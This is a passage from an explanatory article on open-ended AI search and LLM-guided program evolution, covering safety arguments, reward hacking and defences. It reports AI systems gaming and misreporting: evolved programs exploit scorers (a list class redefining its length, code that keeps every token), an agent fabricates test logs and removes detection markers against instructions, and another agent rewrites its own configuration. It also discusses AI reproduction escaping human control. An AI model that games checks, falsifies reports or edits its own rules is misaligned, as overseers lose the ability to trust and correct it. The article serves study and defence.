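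Ecoffet and colleagues collect mixed evidence on whether evolution can be steered. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations. But an attempt to breed bees that produced more honey led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control pests caused great ecological damage without affecting the pests. The foxes lived in captivity and the breeders chose every parent, whereas the bees and toads bred on their own in the wild. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations, but they propose experiments, such as stopping an open-ended run partway, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge.

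### Safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, go further and argue that researchers must deal with the risks in advance. They released it as a preprint in February 2025 and presented a revised version in July 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Part of their argument follows from a definition of open-endedness they take from Hughes and colleagues, under which a system's output must be both novel and learnable to an observer. Let L(t, u) be the average error an observer makes when predicting the output at time u after watching the system until time t. Novelty means that for every future time u, there is a later time v for which

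L(t, v) > L(t, u)

So if an inspector examines the system once and then stops watching, some later outputs will always be harder to predict than earlier ones. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a single safety test before release cannot be enough. Learnability means that whenever t comes before u and u before v,

L(u, v) < L(t, v)

An inspector who keeps watching therefore predicts later outputs better than one who stopped. This half of the definition is more encouraging and supports the call for continuous oversight.

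A program could meet both conditions and remain harmless, for example by inventing new chess puzzles forever. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about drifting values needs a further assumption about what people value. They also propose an "impossible triangle", in which a system cannot maximize safety, speed and novelty together. This is plausible if people have to check each output, because checking takes time, especially for new kinds of output. Sheth and colleagues do not measure the trade-off.

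Their real cases involve OpenClaw, a software agent that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. One agent began deleting a user's emails after the software shortened the agent's memory to save space and lost an instruction to ask for confirmation. Because the cause was lost memory, the case is only weak evidence about open-ended search. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and its user noticed the change in behavior only two weeks later. This case is closer to the problem they have in mind because the agent changed the rules meant to guide it.

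They suggest limiting how much each output may differ from the last, keeping exploration close to behavior already known to be safe, and testing systems in sealed environments. The strictness of these measures would depend on the application, with more freedom for art and games than for drug discovery. They first say these risks need attention "before further development", but in reply to critics they say they do not want to restrict development broadly.

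### AI systems that reproduce

In Sheth and colleagues' examples, an agent changes over time. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry are more worried about AI systems that copy themselves, and they draw on decades of digital evolution experiments in a 2026 paper in *PNAS*. In their abstract, quoted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Sims's creatures are close to the first kind and Tierra's programs to the second.

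They expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do, because an AI system could pass on what it had learned and design improvements instead of waiting for lucky mutations. According to Stuff, they suggest that a language model could work out which abilities it needed to survive and copy itself, then find code that provided them. They consider it less dangerous for people to control AI evolution as a breeder would, although a system might still escape that control. Their main recommendation, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete".

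The digital experiments support parts of this argument. Tierra's parasites evolved without anyone asking for them, and its programs competed for memory without a score that Ray could have corrected. But Tierra's programs could run only on Ray's simulated computer, and an AI agent with internet access has no such barrier. The experiments don't show how likely an AI system is to copy itself outside human control, or whether it could pay for the computing power it would need. Controlling reproduction also doesn't guarantee the intended result. Ofria decided which mutants could stay in his Avida population, but organisms still evolved that passed his test and then replicated faster.

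### The case for open-ended search

Supporters argue that some discoveries are out of reach for any search with a fixed goal. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Hughes and colleagues, makes the most ambitious version of this claim in its title. Hughes and colleagues also treat solutions to the safety problems as minimum requirements, and say researchers should not try to build a powerful open-ended system without them. Open-ended methods can also help with safety, for example by generating unusual inputs that expose weaknesses in other AI systems. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but argue that the same novelty can produce failures nobody has tested for.

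O'Reilly's *Open-endedness* observes that even evolutionary algorithms designed for variety soon run out of new things to find. If that remains true, the most serious risks of endless novelty and its benefits are both some way off.

A common objection is that these systems are less free of goals than their name implies. *TerraLingua* points out that earlier open-ended systems used fixed materials and a definition of "interesting" that researchers chose in advance. In novelty search, the researcher decides which differences count. A MAP-Elites user chooses the features and the measure of performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of varied versions but still tests them on programming tasks. Picbreeder's designers chose functions that favor symmetry, and its users selected the images.

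The objection weakens the claim that such systems have no goal, but it also means that designers can influence them. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a way to measure this influence. A researcher would label some cells of a MAP-Elites map as desirable and others as forbidden, and the search would have to fill the desirable cells with good solutions without ever producing one for a forbidden cell. This is harder than filtering the results, because a filter can reject a dangerous design only after the search has found it.

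## Language models as the source of mutations

Mutations in Tierra and Avida were random, and selection had to separate the few useful ones from the many harmful ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, and similar systems instead use a language model to read a program and rewrite part of it. Because the model was trained on large amounts of human-written code, its changes tend to resemble those a programmer would try. A fitness function still determines which programs are kept, and some evolved programs still score well in ways its designers didn't intend.

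### The AlphaEvolve loop

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe the three things that an AlphaEvolve user supplies: a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. The system then repeats a cycle like this one:

```
1  pick a parent program from the database, favoring high scores
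2  write a prompt with the parent, its score and a few other programs
3  have the language model suggest changes to the parent
4  run the changed program and score it
5  store the program and its score, then go back to step 1
```

A run can last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs. When the model is shown several programs at once, it can combine ideas from them in a single mutation, much as crossover does.

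*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) used a system built on OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to speed up the training of a small language model. The fastest known training program had taken 175.2 seconds. After about 900 candidates, the system produced one that took 172.7 seconds, mainly because it stored some of the model's largest matrices with less numerical precision.

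These systems often divide the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, which stops one early success from taking over. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used five islands and copied each island's top 10% to its neighbors after every 50 programs. AlphaEvolve combines islands with MAP-Elites.

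### What informed mutations change

Random code rarely works, and only about one in 1.5 million random Avida genomes could copy itself. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 make 8,000 independent attempts at each of two geometry problems. The model produced a valid program in 5,988 of its attempts at packing circles into a square. It did so in 1,612 of its attempts at the Heilbronn triangle problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. These tasks differ too much from self-copying for an exact comparison, but a language model clearly wastes far fewer attempts.

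A language model can also change many lines at once. In the Avida case study, EQU appeared after 111 steps, most of them tiny. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each, covering four evolutionary systems and 16 tasks. The best program was typically six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest tasks. Some Avida lineages crossed a fitness valley, which a model can avoid by writing all the parts of a new method in one edit.

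Pelleriti and colleagues found that changes to numerical settings were the most common kind of edit the models made, but edits that brought in an outside library, made the code more efficient or changed its overall design were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run. A model has no memory of earlier attempts unless the prompt includes them. Ishibashi and colleagues let their model search a database of past attempts, but saw no clear benefit in two runs per setting.

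### Programs that exploited the evaluator

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Reward hacking was a frequent problem. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. The study does not print the code, but a few lines of Python are enough to do this:

```
class BigList(list):
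    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000

points = BigList([p1, p2, p3])
```

If the task is to find as many points as possible and the evaluation function calculates the score as `len(points)`, this program scores a million with three points. The evaluation function is unchanged, but it uses the program's own definition of length. Counting the points one by one would give 3, though a program could also redefine how Python steps through the list. Accepting only Python's ordinary list type would prevent both tricks.

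Random mutation would almost never produce a working class like this, but some exploits need only a tiny change. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes evolving programs that save memory in language models. A language model stores data about every token, or piece of text, it has read. The evolved program had to rank the tokens by importance and discard the data for the lowest-ranked ones, which made up 88% of the tokens in the final tests.

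Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model that discarded nothing. When the researchers looked at individual tokens, they found that both programs kept all of them. The original code arranged the tokens so that the k most important came last, and then took the last k. A mutation had deleted the five characters that did the second part:

```
np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]     returns k tokens
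np.argpartition(scores, -k)          returns every token
```

The evaluator never checked how many tokens a program returned. With the missing characters restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The team had separately developed a policy that scored 84.6.

In a later run, comments in the code marked the selection step as off-limits. By iteration 1,073, the search had found a good program that actually discarded tokens. By iteration 1,264, a program with a rewritten selection step that kept every token had overtaken it, and the search did not retain the earlier program. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and the software that applied the edits didn't enforce them.

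Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes an AI agent that used an existing language model to write software and to propose changes to its own tools and procedures. It reports that, with the language models of the time, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions without self-modification or without an archive of earlier agents did worse.

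Sometimes the agent produced a log of successful software tests that it had never run, and later treated the log as genuine. The researchers created a score for this fault and had the system improve that score. Many new versions reduced the fault, but others got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect it, despite an instruction not to change them. The researchers noticed because they had a record of every change.

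In each of these cases, the evaluator relied on something the candidate controlled, whether the length of a list, the number of tokens kept or the markers in a log. Preventing candidates from editing the evaluation function does not stop them from changing the information it receives.

A score can also mislead without any exploit. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to generate about 2,500 classifier designs. They believe a large early gain came partly from random variation in the scores. If all 2,500 designs were equally good and their scores followed a bell curve, the best would score about 3.5 standard deviations above average by luck. Averaging four tests per design would cut this to about 1.7. The team reduced the problem by testing each design with several random seeds. In a different experiment, their evaluator counted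 a missing reply as a success, so some evolved inputs scored well by preventing any reply.

### How often scores overstate progress

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compared the scores that agents could see with their results on hidden tests. The visible score rose without any real improvement in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and in 46.8% of attempts at algorithm-design problems. The proportion of such cases grew from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100. All of them count as reward hacking under the study's definition, which also covers ordinary overfitting, where a change helps on the visible tasks but doesn't carry over to others.

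Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used a similar comparison on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the hidden tests combined them. The written specification required every combination that the hidden tests used. On one task, building a compiler for the C language, a single run produced these two programs:

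| | Lines of code | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |

The agent had made the lookup table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the results. The finished program recognized each test and printed the stored answer. Selection favored it over the real compiler because the search had access only to the first set of tests.

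Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Such a gap can arise because the agent exploited the tests or because it couldn't do the harder job, and SpecBench's measure does not distinguish the two.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search method affects the gap less than the model's capability does. They give no effect sizes for this comparison, and their results are mixed. One agent, Claude Code, had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods. The method made a noticeable difference for the other two agents, but in opposite directions. AIDE, which branches from the best candidate so far, gave Codex its highest hidden score and OpenCode its largest gap.

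Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but Ishibashi and colleagues found more exploits with a stronger model. They had a second agent inspect every program their system produced for a circle-packing task. It flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs as exploits in one setting and 16.6% in another, but none of the weaker model's. They tested one task, with two runs per setting. The two findings may still be compatible. Most of SpecBench's gap came from incomplete work, which a more capable model should produce less often, while finding a flaw in scoring code may take skill.

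The quality of the evaluator probably also matters a lot. Oved and colleagues checked the best program from each of their runs on five tasks. The tasks included transaction scheduling, which arranges database operations; Cloudcast, which plans how to send data cheaply between data centers; and PRISM, which schedules work for servers that run language models.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
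|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Scheduling 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Delivering no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Reporting a false price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No invalid answers | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangles | No invalid answers | 0 of 120 |

The last two scorers checked that each answer was valid before scoring it. In Ishibashi and colleagues' version of circle packing, by contrast, some programs scored more than ten billion. The score was the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, so a valid answer can't score above 13. The two studies also used different models and gave them different access to files, so the scorer may not be the only reason for the difference.

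A rare exploit can still dominate a search. In the worst run on transaction scheduling, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

### How much is due to evolution

Researchers usually test whether evolution helps by comparing it with independent sampling, in which the model writes many programs from scratch and the researcher keeps the best. Oved and colleagues argue that these comparisons have favored evolution because they give both methods the same number of programs. With gpt-5-mini, an evolutionary step used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because the prompt had to include earlier programs, while an independent attempt used 4,000 to 6,000. Forty million tokens would be enough for about 1,500 evolutionary steps at 27,000 tokens each, or 8,000 independent attempts at 5,000.

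After removing exploits, they compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling, giving each the same token budget. The table shows how much better the best evolved score was than independent sampling's. The ranges cover the three methods, and a dash means they did not run the test.

| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | – |
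| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | – |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | – | 53% to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | – | 15% to 25% |
| PRISM | About 0% | – | 6% to 15% |

With gpt-5-mini, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. Oved and colleagues call their margins lower bounds, because evolution was still improving at the end of the comparison, while independent sampling had almost stopped. The results for Gemini show that evolution's advantage depends on both the model and the task.

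Independent sampling involves selection but no inheritance, so this comparison measures what inheritance adds. Inheritance was essential in Avida because a random genome had almost no chance of performing EQU. A language model starts with methods that people have already worked out, so a program it writes from scratch may come close to the best known answer. Inheritance then matters mainly when a good program has room for many further improvements, which is how Oved and colleagues explain the Heilbronn results.

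Ishibashi and colleagues found that using more tokens on each mutation gave better results. Their system, Vesper, let the model read files, run tests and correct its mistakes before submitting a program. OpenEvolve, with the same model and the same total of 40 million tokens, made many more programs, using a single request for each.

| System | Programs | Tokens per program | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
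| Vesper | 452 | 89,600 | 2.636 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.541 |

The systems differed in several ways, so extra thought may not explain the whole gap. But correcting programs before submission leaves fewer failures for selection to discard.

Human choices can matter more than either. Poudel and colleagues' best policy ranked tokens by three measures of the attention they received, which the researchers had arrived at by repeatedly redesigning the task when progress stalled. The starting program for the final run already scored about 91.2, and evolution raised this to 91.4 by adjusting the weights.

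Five other runs, of 500 iterations each, began with a program that used different measures. The code listed 17 measures, but no program in these runs used the three that worked. A later run found them only after the researchers had rewritten the part of the code that the model could edit. This suggests that a language model's mutations can stay close to the parent program even when the code lists better options. Poudel and colleagues used a fairly small model and think that a stronger one might do better.

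### Length and idle code in evolved programs

Few studies have measured whether programs evolved with language models bloat, and the available figures mostly concern length. On mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues found that the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.7 times as many numerical constants. On programming-contest tasks, where the starting programs were already large, length barely changed. These increases are modest compared with the growth in Langdon's experiments, but the runs lasted only 100 iterations. AlphaEvolve's programs are often thousands of lines long.

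Other work suggests that models do add unnecessary code. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found that repeated prompting tends to make the code more complex, which sometimes worsens its performance. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) describes a similar tendency, compares it to bloat in genetic programming and proposes a way to control it.

None of these findings shows how much of the code is idle. Pelleriti and colleagues' software can remove parts of a stored program and score it again, which would make large-scale knockout tests possible.

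Programs may also grow for different reasons than in genetic programming. Idle code should protect a program less from a language model, which chooses where to edit, than from random crossover. However, text that never runs can still affect evolution, because the model reads it when writing the next version. Late in Kramár and colleagues' AlphaEvolve run, the best programs had comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which the team suspects came from a prompt that had asked for crazy ideas.

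### Defenses and what they miss

Private tests can reveal overfitting that is not apparent from public scores. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score improved.

A hidden test doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the visible one. The programs from Poudel and colleagues that kept every token also scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, which didn't count tokens either. When Oved and colleagues ran the Cloudcast programs again, the simulator accepted the same false prices. They had to compare the submitted plans with the real network to find the error.

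Turning hidden tests into visible ones gives the search more guidance, but the results are mixed. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for a database program but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. It hardly changed on several other tasks.

Another defense is to review the experiment before it starts. The AlphaEvolve interface includes an AI critic that looks for flaws that have allowed exploits in the past. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it caught common problems, but new exploits still often appeared during runs. Users learned to run short experiments first, inspect the results and revise the evaluation function before starting a long run. This takes time, but it can uncover loopholes that nobody had anticipated.

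Ishibashi and colleagues' second agent inspects each candidate during the run and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. This should prevent an exploit from taking over, as one did in the transaction-scheduling run. They say the check improved results for the stronger model, but their table shows the same best valid score, 2.636, with and without the check. For the weaker model, which produced no exploits, the check used tokens without any benefit, and the best score fell from 2.636 to 2.627. In the runs without the check, the researchers threw out all scores above 3. This worked because the false scores were far too high to be real, but it would miss an exploit that raised a score by only 1%.

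In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, having agents criticize their own work reduced reward hacking on graphics-processor code by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It did not consistently help on the algorithm-design problems, and in some settings it made reward hacking worse.

The evaluator can instead enforce the rules directly. Jin and colleagues' system lets the model edit the whole training program but replaces certain parts just before each test, including the data and the formula that measures the trained model's errors. As a result, the search cannot benefit from a better formula, a limitation Jin and colleagues accept in order to prevent exploits. Poudel and colleagues now reject any program that returns the wrong number of tokens, instead of giving it a low score. Such rules are reliable, but only for conditions that someone has thought of in advance.

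A final option is to keep changing the test. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) did this with Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a memory of about 8,000 cells and try to crash one another, for example by overwriting an opponent's next instruction with one that stops it. Unlike a program in Tierra, a warrior can write anywhere in the shared memory. A language model wrote the mutations, and MAP-Elites kept a variety of strategies.

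Warriors that each evolved against a single fixed opponent could together defeat or match 283 of 294 human-written programs. But any one warrior defeated only about 28% of the human-written programs, because it had adapted too closely to the opponent it had trained against. The researchers then ran a series of rounds in which each new warrior faced all the earlier winners. Over these rounds, the warriors did better against human-written programs they had never met during evolution. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike.

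A warrior in the later rounds could no longer succeed by exploiting one opponent's weakness. But the simulator stayed the same in every round, so a warrior that exploited a fault in it would keep that advantage against every added opponent.
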